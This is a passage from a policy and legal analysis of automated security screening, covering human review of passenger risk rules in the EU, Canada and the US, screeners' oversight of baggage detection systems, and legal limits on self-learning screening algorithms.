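The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, argues for a stricter test in its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). Under this test, the facts behind the targeting must be able to support reasonable suspicion before the software assesses anyone. This is difficult to apply to a rule aimed at strangers, because before a match the unit knows only that certain travel habits are more common among, say, traffickers. If most people with those habits are innocent, the rule gives weak grounds for suspecting any one of them, and the reviewer has to find further grounds. The board's test would at least force an agency to justify a rule before using it on the public.

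### What has changed since 2022

National governments have been slow to apply the judgment. According to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, members of the European Parliament were worried as early as November 2022 that states were trying to get round it. In March 2025 the EDPB reported that some states had begun to adapt but that there was "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* (Forget, 2025) calls the Court a bulwark because of its strict conditions. That fairly describes the case law, but the conditions help passengers only where national authorities apply them.

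The Court held that states may not keep every passenger's data beyond six months, although the directive provides for five years. Germany changed its practice before it changed its law. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that in 2025 the German system automatically deleted 585.5 million records after six months and kept 398,886 with identifying details masked.

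Amending the German statute has taken longer. In October 2024 the airline association BDL registered its lobbying on a bill to adapt the passenger data act to the judgment. In the entry, *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten* (2024), BDL says it fears the bill would make collecting and sending data much more complex for airlines. BDL updated the entry in July 2026, so the bill may still have been pending then.

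Germany also processes flights within the EU, and at the end of 2025 it covered every route arriving from another member state and 235 departing routes. The Court allows a state facing a genuine terrorist threat, whether present or foreseeable, to cover all such flights, but only for a limited time. The EDPB accepts nearly complete coverage without such a threat if the state assesses the flights individually, and it recommends repeating the assessment at least every six months. Whether Germany's coverage is lawful therefore depends on how seriously officials assess each route.

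The German figures on human review are more recent. The 2024 figures come from an earlier answer, the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). The passenger totals count frequent flyers more than once.

| Germany | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
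| Cases from risk rules | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases passed on after human review | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Share passed on | 42% | 41% |
| Measures against listed people found at the airport | 10,426 | 12,819 |

German reviewers rejected almost three in five cases, a lower rate than the five in six the Court cited, but the German figures count cases rather than individuals and come from one country several years later. Alerts for objects such as stolen identity documents also make up much of what the unit passes on. The government counted 76,204 such referrals in 2025 and had no analysis of their outcomes.

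The unit probably has enough staff to review cases properly. Even if only half of its 100 posts went to reviewing matches, each reviewer would handle about 22 cases a working day. The officer in the earlier hypothetical could get through that many flags in under four minutes.

Much less information is available about the risk rules, which Germany calls patterns. In October 2025 the unit was running 83 of them: 53 for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. Seventeen had run for more than a year, including one that dated from December 2021, before the Court's judgment. A unit can review a rule and decide to keep it, so an old rule has not necessarily been neglected. The government does not say how many of the 4,615 cases from patterns were confirmed on review, or whether any led to an arrest.

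The rules may soon change again. The European Commission's web page *Passenger name record (PNR)* says that the Commission is evaluating the directive. Under two regulations that the EU adopted in December 2024, airlines' data will go through a central router, which was not yet operating in June 2026. heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* describes an internal Council paper on extending the system beyond air travel. If the EU does that, units will need more reviewers or have to spend less time on each match.

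### Canada's scenarios

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) assesses passengers before they land, using much the same data. In 2019–20 it received data on 33.9 million inbound travellers. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent watchdog, examined the programme as it operated between November 2020 and September 2021. *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* (2023) found that no legislation explicitly discusses the programme, but NSIRA was satisfied that the Customs Act and the immigration act authorize the CBSA to collect passenger data and use it for targeting.

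Section 4 of the Protection of Passenger Information Regulations contemplates the use of PNR data to analyse trends and develop risk indicators, but only to identify people who have or may have committed a terrorism offence or a serious transnational crime. Canada adopted these limits to honour a 2006 agreement with the EU, which has since expired. The limits legally cover only PNR data that airlines provide under the immigration act, but CBSA's policy is to apply them to the whole programme. The EU and Canada signed a new agreement in October 2024, and the Council of the EU approved its conclusion in April 2025, according to the European Commission.

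CBSA selects passengers in two ways. In the automated method, staff write "scenarios", each a set of indicators drawn from intelligence and past seizures. Software compares all inbound passengers with each scenario and selects anyone who meets all its conditions. In the manual method, an officer chooses a flight that seems risky, reads the passenger list and picks people using what NSIRA calls a personal "mental model" of high-risk travellers.

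An officer then assesses each selected passenger. The officer searches government databases and may look at social media. If the concern involves national security, the officer must also ask United States Customs and Border Protection for information. If the officer cannot "negate" the risk, the Canada Border Services Agency issues a "target", an instruction to officers at the airport to send the passenger for further examination. The airport officers question the passenger and may search luggage or, with a manager's approval, electronic devices.

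Under Canada's procedure, uncertainty counts against the traveller, whereas an EU unit must find something that supports reasonable suspicion. Someone with a common name and few official records might become a target in Canada, while an EU unit would drop the match. Canada can defend its approach because border officers may briefly question any arriving traveller without suspicion, and targeting someone is not a finding that they have broken the law.

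NSIRA reviewed the templates for the scenarios active in May 2021, the supporting documents for 12 of them and a sample of 83 targets. Every scenario had a purpose that the Customs Act allowed. But in several cases the paperwork did not explain precisely why the agency linked its concern to terrorism or serious transnational crime, so NSIRA could not verify compliance with the regulation.

The manual method was harder to check than the software because officers had not recorded why they chose particular people. NSIRA therefore could not verify that they had complied even with the broader limits in the Customs Act. The software had to follow a written rule, so NSIRA at least had a document to examine.

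NSIRA also found that CBSA could not consistently justify the indicators it used. Some distinguished between travellers by age, sex, or national or ethnic origin. Canadian law allows such distinctions if the government can justify them, while the EU directive bans ethnic origin as a criterion. Canada's approach lets the agency respond to specific intelligence about a group, but good records are essential because a rule's legality depends on the evidence behind it. NSIRA recommended better documentation, training and oversight, and collecting data that would reveal discrimination.

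### Quiet Skies

In the United States, TSA based its rules for selecting passengers on intelligence. Some rules described travel patterns like those of terrorists, and others used details of a partly identified terrorist. In 2023, majority staff of the Senate homeland security committee (HSGAC) described two sets of these rules. One set, Silent Partner, applied to flights bound for the United States, and passengers who matched a rule received extra screening before the flight.

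Quiet Skies rules were a subset of these, aimed at threats inside the country. They extended the extra screening to the passenger's domestic flights after the international trip, until the passenger met removal conditions that TSA kept secret. According to DHS, a match did not make someone a suspected terrorist or by itself put them on the watchlist.

Passengers selected for extra screening had "SSSS" on their boarding passes. The Senate staff found that generally neither the passenger nor the screener knew why. TSA used the same checkpoint procedure for a watchlist match, a rule match and a random selection. A screener could search a passenger thoroughly but could not notice that a rule had selected the wrong person, so the search did not amount to a human review of the match.

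DHS's main control came earlier in the process, when its civil rights, privacy and legal offices reviewed the rules every quarter with similar offices at TSA. A 2018 statute required a review every 120 days and also required TSA to use Silent Partner and Quiet Skies when scheduling air marshals. Congress therefore knew about both programmes and relied on them, which gives TSA a better argument that it has authority to run them than it would have for an entirely new risk score.

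Regular reviews did not show whether the rules worked, and GAO concluded in 2019 that TSA could clarify its review processes and better measure the rules' effectiveness. The reviews could also miss the combined effect of many programmes. The committee counted at least 22 reasons for extra screening, ten from TSA, ten from CBP and two from elsewhere. A traveller who stopped matching one rule could start matching another, and neither agency collected the data needed to see whether the same people or groups were repeatedly searched.

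The count of 22 gives little information about how often each reason applied. Most "SSSS" marks in recent years came from random selection, according to TSA data that the HSGAC staff cite. Repeated searches therefore do not prove that someone is on a list or matches a rule. But TSA does not tell passengers why they were selected, so someone who keeps matching a bad rule cannot tell whether the searches are random.

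DHS ended Quiet Skies in June 2025 without announcing a direct replacement. Watchlist matching and random selection did not depend on the programme. Quiet Skies was only a subset of the Silent Partner rules, so closing it did not by itself stop TSA from using rules to select passengers on flights into the country. If officials misused the programme for political purposes, as its critics have alleged, quarterly reviews failed to prevent it. An office that checks whether a rule is reasonable may not see how officials use it against a particular person.

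### Reviewing the match or approving the rule

Checking a rule before approving it can reveal faults that affect everyone it selects, such as weak intelligence, an unlawful purpose or the use of a forbidden characteristic, but it cannot reveal a mistake about one passenger because nobody knows yet whom the rule will select. A person who reviews the match afterwards can notice that the passenger is a namesake, that an alert is out of date or that an odd itinerary has an innocent explanation.

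The European figures are good evidence that match review can work, because reviewers who reject five matches in six are not simply approving the software's output. But this evidence is mostly about database matches, at least in Germany, where risk rules produced less than 2% of cases in 2025. Checking whether a passport is stolen is much easier than deciding whether a last-minute ticket is suspicious. Nobody has published comparable figures for risk rules alone.

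A reviewer also struggles to detect a bad rule from a single file. In another invented example, a rule selects 600 passengers a year, and reviewers correctly reject 580 of the matches because those passengers are seasonal workers going home. The unit has still examined the travel of 580 innocent people, and it will do the same next year unless someone adds up the results.

If reviewers record why they rejected each match, the unit can total the reasons for each rule and narrow or withdraw rules that mostly select seasonal workers. A count of rejections alone would show that a rule performs badly, but not how to fix it. The unit would also need to check a sample of accepted matches, since a careless reviewer who accepts everything would make a bad rule look accurate.

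When a risk rule can lead to questioning, arrest or refusal of boarding, a duty to review each match and record reasons is therefore a better control than approval of the rule. It protects the passenger at the time and produces evidence about the rule. Approval is still necessary, because a rule based on religion would be unlawful even if reviewers rejected every match. As NSIRA's findings show, an agency that relies on officers' judgement without a written rule may be unable to demonstrate that it selected anyone lawfully.

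For a brief search, individual review may do more harm than good, because a Canadian officer who searches government databases and social media learns far more about a traveller than a screener who looks through a bag. A legislature could reasonably let an approved rule select people for brief searches without a review of each match, as long as the agency measured what the searches found and withdrew rules that performed no better than random selection.

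## At the checkpoint, what may a machine clear alone, and do people catch its errors?

The EU requires a person to review every passenger match before it goes to the police, but machines routinely clear checked bags without anyone looking at the images. Automatic clearance is spreading to cabin bags and face checks. Tests of professional screeners working with detection machines provide some evidence of how much a person adds.

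### Checked bags

Airports usually screen checked bags in stages. An explosives detection system (EDS), often a computed tomography scanner, first examines the contents and raises an alarm if something resembles an explosive. If there is no alarm, the bag continues to the aircraft. If there is one, a screener studies the image, and if they cannot rule out a bomb, staff swab the bag for traces of explosive or open it.

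According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, second-stage screeners of checked bags mainly judge an object on which the machine has already alarmed. Screeners at a passenger checkpoint also have to search the image for anything suspicious.

Section 5.1 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains the EU's public rules on checked bags. As it stood in January 2020, airports could use a hand search, X-ray, explosive detection systems (EDS), explosive trace detection or dogs, alone or in combination. If the screener could not determine whether a bag contained a prohibited article, the airport had to reject the bag or screen it again. The section did not require a screener to view each image.

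The public text seems to allow automatic clearance of checked bags. The section on cabin bags required a screener or approved software to examine each image, but the drafters left that sentence out of the section on checked bags. One could still argue that a screener who never sees an image has not determined anything about the bag. Commission decision C(2015) 8005, which is not public, contains further rules and may add conditions.

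The regulation limits what the machine can clear. As amended by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), it requires explosive detection systems (EDS) to raise an alarm for explosives and for any item that prevents the machine from detecting them. A bomb hidden behind a dense block of metal should therefore trigger a check.

In the United States, TSA can also release a checked bag automatically, since section 44901 does not require anyone to view an image that raised no alarm. The later stages still depend on people. In an early assessment of the CTX-5000 SP, an explosives scanner for checked bags, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the system's overall effectiveness depended on how well people resolved its alarms, and that their performance varied with how fast the bags came through.

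### Cabin bags

Cabin bags are harder to clear automatically because passengers may not take guns or knives into the cabin and EDS detects only explosives. Newer software, which the EU calls automated prohibited items detection (APID), searches the image for other forbidden items too.

The 2015 regulation originally let "auto clear software" examine an X-ray or EDS image in place of a screener. The 2023 amendment, which applied from April of that year, allows this only when APID software works together with EDS.

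| Equipment for cabin bags | Must a screener view every image? | What must follow an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X-ray | Yes | No separate rule, but staff reject or rescreen a bag if the screener is unsure |
| EDS without APID, installed before 1 July 2023 | Yes | The screener resolves it, using a second method if an article is unclear |
| EDS without APID, installed later | Yes | Staff screen the bag again by an additional method |
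| EDS with APID | No, the software may examine it instead | Explosives alarm: an additional method. Prohibited-item alarm: the screener must be satisfied |

The amendment reduced the screener's role in two ways. Software may now clear a bag that no one has looked at, which removes a chance for a person to catch what the machine missed. On most equipment, screeners also may no longer dismiss an explosives alarm just by studying the image, so they have fewer chances to overrule a correct alarm.

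Airports generally need an EU Stamp, a mark of approval, before they install APID software. The regulation sets three standards but leaves the detection rates to the decision that is not public, so passengers cannot find out how many knives the software may miss. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, April 2026) reports that one manufacturer's software has met Standard 1 and is approved for "alarm-only screening workflows", in which screeners look only at images that raise an alarm.

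American law has no equivalent of the EU provision on who must examine an image, so a challenge to alarm-only screening of cabin bags would probably rest on the federal employee rule.

### Faces

EU passengers have a legal right to refuse a body scanner. The airport must tell them so beforehand and offer another method that includes at least a hand search. Travellers who want to avoid TSA's face verification rely on agency policy, which lets them decline the photograph and have an officer compare them with their identity document. The officer can also make this comparison when the software reports no match, and can overrule the result.

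In May 2025, after a six-year investigation, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its staff's report on this programme. According to The Record, the report stressed that participation must remain optional and called for more transparency and better procedures to protect privacy and accuracy. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* says the report praised some safeguards but found consent practices unclear. The report also recommended that TSA not expand the programme further until it determines that the benefits outweigh the added risks to privacy and civil liberties. EPIC notes that TSA had not disclosed a schedule for privacy compliance reviews or promised to give oversight bodies the results.

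A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill on TSA's face recognition the day before the report came out. One sponsor, Senator Jeff Merkley, said in a summary of the bill that TSA planned to extend the technology to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. Without a statute, TSA could change its policy to withdraw the option to refuse face recognition.

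An option to refuse also depends on how officers treat people who use it. The Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply To Fly?*, which mainly covers March 2024 to June 2025, includes recommendations on preventing and redressing disrespectful treatment. The group, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, drew on responses from hundreds of travellers at 91 airports. Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment* says the group asked TSA to suspend the programme and to create a dedicated complaint procedure by December 2025. A campaigning group's survey is reasonable evidence that some travellers had trouble, but not of how many did.

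The software rarely fails to match genuine travellers to their documents. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that DHS's own tests found more than 99% accuracy overall and 98% for volunteers who identified as Black, the lowest rate of any group. A Black traveller would therefore be roughly twice as likely as the average traveller to need a manual check. These figures do not measure how often the software would accept an impostor.

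High accuracy makes the officer's job harder in one respect. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 travellers pass a desk and one is using someone else's passport. If the software fails to match 1% of genuine travellers, the officer sees a "no match" result for about 100 of them and at most one impostor. The officer will soon expect every "no match" to be a mistake. Almost every "match" will be correct, so the officer also has little reason to check those closely, and at an eGate there may be no officer checking them.

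### Alarms that screeners dismiss

The first of these habits, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect, is that people who have seen many false alarms start to ignore correct ones. The best evidence of it in security screening comes from simulated bag checks by professional screeners.

In Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger's *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), 122 airport screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives in X-ray images. A simulated detection system drew red frames around areas that might contain explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag was safe. Bare explosives, which lack a trigger and detonator, are especially hard to recognize because they often look like a harmless organic mass. A passenger could combine them with the missing parts after the checkpoint.

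The experiment compared three machine settings. The first resembled scanners then in use, the second produced fewer false alarms, and the third imitated a policy of switching detection on for only a quarter of bags. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), where Huegli describes the study, gives the rates.

| Machine setting | Explosives that set off an alarm | Harmless bags that set off an alarm | Alarms that were correct | Alarms on which screeners acted |
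|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like scanners then in use | 86% | 20% | about 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | about 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | about 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. They accepted correct alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false alarms. But with the first setting, they dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Searching every bag that set off an alarm would have found more of these explosives.

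The effect may well be stronger at a real checkpoint. Airports project stored pictures of threats into images of real bags, and covert testers carry simulated bombs, but still only 1–2% of images contain a real or simulated explosive. At that rate, only about 4–8% of alarms from a machine with the first setting would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment.

Better scanners would help, but most alarms would still be false. If a computed tomography scanner detected 80% of explosives and alarmed on 5% of harmless bags, only about 14–25% of its alarms would be correct. Huegli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms whenever fewer than half are correct, which at these rates would be the case at every checkpoint.

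An airport can avoid the effect by not letting the first screener dismiss alarms. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi, Mendes and colleagues, 2018), screeners at two international airports worked without a detection system, with one whose alarms they could dismiss, or with one whose alarms were final. Final alarms led to the best detection but slightly more false alarms. Sterchi's thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage* (2019), reports that screeners detected more bare explosives only when they could not dismiss the alarm.

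The objection to final alarms is that they slow the queue. Searching 20% of bags by hand is impractical at most checkpoints, as CASRA concedes, but computer simulations suggest that airports could search 5% without extra staff. Whether making every alarm final is practical therefore depends mainly on how often an agency's scanners raise false alarms.

### Bombs that the machine misses

Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for one's own assessment. A screener with this bias may overlook a threat because the machine has not raised an alarm. The same screener can also ignore alarms that the machine does raise.

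In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested 100 screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 98. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to view each of 384 images. The simulated machine raised an alarm on 12 of the 16 images that contained a bomb built into a laptop or other device, and it also raised 34 false alarms. One group saw the devices in separate trays, and another saw them packed inside bags. A third group saw them in trays but had no help from a machine.

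| Result with the machine's help | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners also missed | 60% | 82% |
| False alarms on which screeners acted | 13% | 8% |

By these figures, screeners and the machine together found roughly half of the bombs in trays and about 40% of those in bags. The machine alone had alarmed on 75% of the bombs. Giving a person the final decision therefore made detection considerably worse, although it also spared many harmless passengers a search.

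The researchers attribute the bombs that both the machine and the screeners missed to over-reliance on the machine. That is probably part of the reason, but the bombs were also very hard to see. Screeners without the machine did worse than the group that had its help and saw devices in trays, so they must have missed about half of the bombs or more. The experiment is better evidence that people failed to catch the machine's misses than that the machine caused this failure.

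Screeners did better in a later experiment. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. The machine again alarmed on 75% of bombs, but the screeners found between 90% and 93% of all bombs. Even if they accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the machine missed.

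The bombs in the later study were not built into electronic devices, so trained screeners had a better chance of recognizing their parts. They also appeared in 12% of the images, compared with about 4% in the earlier study, and people tend to find a larger share of threats when threats are common. Threats are rarer at real checkpoints. Still, the result is good evidence that people can add a great deal when the task is within human ability.

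With a machine like the one in the 2025 experiment, an alarm-only checkpoint would release 25 of every 100 bombs without anyone viewing their images, whereas the screeners would have caught at least 15 of those 25. Better software might make up for the loss of those detections. None of these experiments tested certified APID software without a person viewing the images, so they cannot show whether that software would.

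The 2025 study also found that a false alarm can lead screeners to miss a real threat elsewhere in the bag. When the machine put a red frame around a harmless object in a bag that also contained a knife, which the software was not designed to find, screeners' miss rate for knives rose by about eight percentage points. The frame may have drawn their attention away, or they may have stopped searching after they had dealt with it. The effect was less consistent for guns, which are easier to spot.

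Independent teams should repeat this work elsewhere. Adrian Schwaninger, who chairs CASRA, is an author of all four experiments and supervised Sterchi's thesis, and the screeners worked in simulations with far more threats than they would see in a normal shift. The cry-wolf effect is the better supported finding because researchers have also observed it in other fields, whereas the number of machine misses that people caught varied greatly between experiments.

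### Working conditions

How well screeners catch the machine's errors seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. When electronic devices stayed inside bags, screeners dismissed more correct alarms and missed more of the bombs that raised no alarm. EU rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags if the airport has sufficiently advanced scanners, because this speeds up the queue. Leaving laptops in also clutters the image the screener sees, so a decision about passengers' convenience can weaken the human check without any change to the rules on screeners.

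The legal limit on continuous screening has less evidence behind it. EU screeners may normally review a continuous flow of images for only 20 minutes and must then stop for at least 10. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and maintaining performance in x-ray baggage inspection at security checkpoints*, notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. Sterchi reports that screeners in a quiet room away from the checkpoint worked for an hour without doing worse, but felt more distress than colleagues who took breaks. A limit may therefore benefit staff even where it does not improve detection. Screeners at a noisy checkpoint may also tire sooner than those in a quiet room.

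Many airports give screeners 15 seconds per image. The 2022 and 2025 experiments used the same limit for everyone, so they cannot show whether people would have caught some of the missed bombs with 30 seconds.

Screeners in the 2022 experiment still dismissed about half of the machine's correct alarms, even though the researchers had told them beforehand how often it detected bombs and how often it raised false alarms. The screeners had also practised on 56 images and learned after each one whether they had been right. Knowing that most alarms are false may even encourage people to dismiss them, unless they are also told to search every bag that sets off an alarm.

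Experience affects what kind of help a screener needs. In the 2018 experiments, experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without a machine, and the machine helped them only with bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job with both. An agency could reasonably give new staff less freedom to dismiss alarms, but even experienced screeners were not good at recognizing bare explosives.

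Screeners get little feedback in real work because they may never find out that they released a dangerous bag. Projected threats allow immediate feedback because the system records where it inserts them. They also let an agency measure each screener's performance, if it collects enough results and the threats are hard enough to find. Asking screeners whether they trust the machine is a poor substitute. In the 2022 study, their stated trust was not significantly related to how often they followed the machine's advice.

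Asking screeners to judge an image before they see the machine's result might reduce both habits. The knife errors in the 2025 study support the idea, because a misplaced frame does less harm when the screener has already searched the whole image. But the screeners in these experiments saw the frames while they searched, so the benefit is untested. A second look would also take time, and an agency should test the procedure before a law requires it everywhere.

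### A duty to decide or a duty to perform

A law that only requires a human to decide would permit the most clearly documented failure in these experiments, in which a person looks at a correct explosives alarm and dismisses it. The EU's 2023 wording is better because it requires staff to screen the bag again by another method. A person still does the work but cannot resolve the alarm by judging the same image that triggered it.

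This argument depends on a bag search being only a small burden on the passenger. If an alarm led to arrest or a ban on flying, making it final would do serious injustice to every passenger wrongly flagged, and the 2022 screeners' ability to reject around nine in ten false alarms would be valuable. The evidence therefore supports requiring physical checks after explosives alarms and letting a person reject the machine's result before the passenger faces anything worse than a search.

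Requiring a person to view every image of a bag that raises no alarm is worthwhile only if people find items the machine missed. They found most of the missed items in one experiment and few in another, so a legislature should not assume either result. It could instead require the agency to show, with hidden test items, that automatic clearance misses no more than a trained person and the machine do together. The agency should publish enough for outsiders to check that it did the comparison, even if it keeps the exact detection rates secret.

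Duties to train and inform screeners are sensible but weak on their own, since trained screeners who knew the error rates still ignored correct alarms. The case for requiring a fixed time per image is weaker still, because none of these studies varied the time. A duty to measure performance would cover both, since an agency that found its officers missing half of the test bombs would have to change the time, the training or the machine until they improved. The same duty could apply to face verification, where testers with borrowed passports would show whether officers notice an impostor whom the software has matched to the passport photo.

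## What duties apply to a system that changes after approval?

A test with a hidden item or a borrowed passport measures the software running that day. The same is true of the tests an agency runs before approving a scanner. The agency records what the scanner misses and how often it raises false alarms, then approves it on the assumption that airports will install the same machine. That assumption holds for years for a metal detector, apart from wear. But a supplier can replace a baggage scanner's software overnight, and the new version may find more explosives and fewer knives.

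Legislators have to decide which changes to an approved system need a check and who does the checking. If the agency required full approval for every change, airports would run old software against new threats, but if it required nothing, its test results would soon no longer apply to the software airports use.

### How a system's performance changes

A self-learning system might give more weight to a route each time officers find drugs on someone who flew it. No one chooses when the change happens, so the agency never has a finished version to test first.

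Retraining is easier to control because engineers build a new fixed model from more recent examples, and the agency can test that model before release. The test has to cover old threats as well as new ones, because a retrained model can be worse at recognizing threats the previous model found.

An agency can also change the alarm threshold without changing the model, which may double the number of people searched. If the agency kept the scores from its original test, it can calculate the new rates of misses and false alarms without testing again.

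A screening system's performance can change even when nobody modifies it. For example, if passengers start carrying a new kind of battery that looks like an explosive in an X-ray image, the scanner's false alarms rise. Janneke Gerards's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) compares training to a snapshot, because the data keep changing after the algorithm is validated. A duty that begins only when someone modifies the system does not cover these changes, and the agency will notice them only if it keeps measuring the system's performance.

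An update to one program can also disrupt another that relies on its output. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update makes the first program more accurate but shifts its ratings, so the second may receive inputs outside the range on which its maker validated it. An airport that set each scanner's threshold by the passenger's risk category would have the same problem, even if each product still passed its supplier's tests.

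### The ban on self-learning passenger criteria

The strictest of these rules comes from the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), which upheld the PNR Directive subject to conditions. The directive lets passenger information units compare bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court held that "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weights.

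Because AI is opaque, a reviewer might be unable to find out why the program matched a passenger, which would defeat the purpose of the human review that the directive requires. The passenger might also be unable to challenge the match in court, particularly on the ground that it was discriminatory.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers a fixed model built by machine learning. On the broad reading, it does. The Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if they were the same thing, and its concern about opacity also applies to a fixed model whose weights no reviewer can interpret. The Court also requires that circumstances pointing towards innocence be taken into account, and a unit would struggle to show that a set of learned weights does this.

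The narrow reading relies on the words "without human intervention or review". A frozen model cannot modify anything, and a person approves each new version. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, argues that the Court barred only systems that can change their criteria without human involvement, systems too opaque for an effective legal remedy, or both. He warns that security agencies could get round the ban by choosing the right software. Thönnes had worked for an organization litigating against the directive, so he had no obvious motive to find gaps in the ban. Gerards calls the paragraph ambiguous and thinks it may allow machine learning under very strict conditions. Another contribution to the debate, in Verfassungsblog (2023), also calls the scope of the ban debatable.

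The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it helps agencies less than it seems to, because a unit with a fixed model would still have to give its reviewers enough information to judge each match and a court enough to examine the criteria. A model that produces only a score would probably meet neither requirement. A unit could avoid much of the dispute by using machine learning to search past cases for patterns and then having staff write the useful ones as ordinary rules. Staff would still need to check those patterns for hidden discrimination because, as Gerards points out, something as innocuous as the distance from a passenger's home to the airport can reveal ethnicity or religion.

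Units must also update their criteria as circumstances change, so a unit that froze a model and never examined it again would break the law too. Gerards doubts that putting people in charge of the criteria prevents discrimination, because people also think in stereotypes. She has more confidence in the Court's requirements for records, explanations and outside supervision.

The ruling may matter beyond PNR data. A further post in the series (Verfassungsblog, 2023) discusses its effect on ETIAS, the EU's travel authorization system for visa-exempt visitors, which may use self-learning algorithms. The Court's reasoning about opacity could apply to ETIAS because the right to an effective remedy applies to all EU legislation. Its reasoning about the word "pre-determined" may not apply, since that word comes from the PNR Directive.

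### France's rule on self-revising algorithms

France's Constitutional Council considered self-learning systems in 2018, when it reviewed a law that let authorities make individual administrative decisions based solely on an algorithm. The law's challengers argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm could not know which rules had been applied, and would in effect have given up its power to make them.

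In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law because it let an algorithm apply only rules and criteria that the responsible authority had set in advance. The authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

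An authority can therefore retrain a model if it validates the new version before using it. The French rule is also narrower than the CJEU's, because it covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone. A self-learning tool could advise a French official without breaking that rule, whereas the CJEU barred such tools from PNR screening even though a person reviews every match.

Two other conditions in the decision could be harder to meet at an airport. An authority may not decide by algorithm alone if legally protected secrets prevent it from disclosing how the algorithm works, so a secret risk score would fail this condition. It also may not do so if the algorithm processes sensitive data, including biometric data, so a face-matching gate could fail too. But the Council was considering ordinary administrative decisions, and the same law put data processing by the police in a separate chapter.

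### Which screening systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates change in more detail than either ruling but applies directly to only part of security screening. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that fixed models also count. Rules written entirely by hand generally do not, which probably excludes traditional passenger risk rules.

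Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act defines one group of these by use, and Défenseur des droits (2025), France's rights ombudsman, notes that the listed areas include law enforcement and migration. The entries most relevant to screening cover systems that assess the security risk of someone entering the EU, profile people in the course of detecting crime, or identify people at the border. Annex III leaves out software that verifies travel documents or only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. An eGate that compares a face with a passport photograph is therefore probably not high-risk, but a program that searches a gallery for a traveller's face is high-risk.

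Annex III does not mention cargo. A model that scores crates would probably come under it only if the authorities also used the model to profile the people who send them. Such profiling may become more common as programmes like the American one collect data on senders' behaviour.

The Act applies only indirectly to aviation security equipment, such as explosives detection systems. Section B of Annex I lists product laws that keep their own approval systems, including the EU's 2008 regulation on civil aviation security. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, leaves only a few of the Act's articles applicable to high-risk AI in those products. One of them, Article 102, amends the 2008 regulation to require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules on approving and using security equipment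 that contains AI.

Article 102 has applied since 27 July 2026. It places a duty on the Commission, so suppliers and airports have no new obligations until the Commission changes the equipment rules. Even then, the new rules might not cover changes made to a system after approval. The Commission must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but the provisions on reassessing a modified system and monitoring it after release are in other parts of the Act.

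Legislators avoided this gap for machinery, which the 2026 regulation moved to Section B. They told the Commission to write the Act's monitoring and incident-reporting duties into the machinery rules, to take effect by 2 August 2028, but gave no such instruction for baggage scanners. The Commission could still add these duties, and its unpublished decision on security equipment may already cover software updates.

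The 2026 regulation also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of Section B products in real conditions under an agreed plan. An airport could use such a test to run a new version of its detection software alongside the old one before relying on it.

### What the AI Act requires when a system changes

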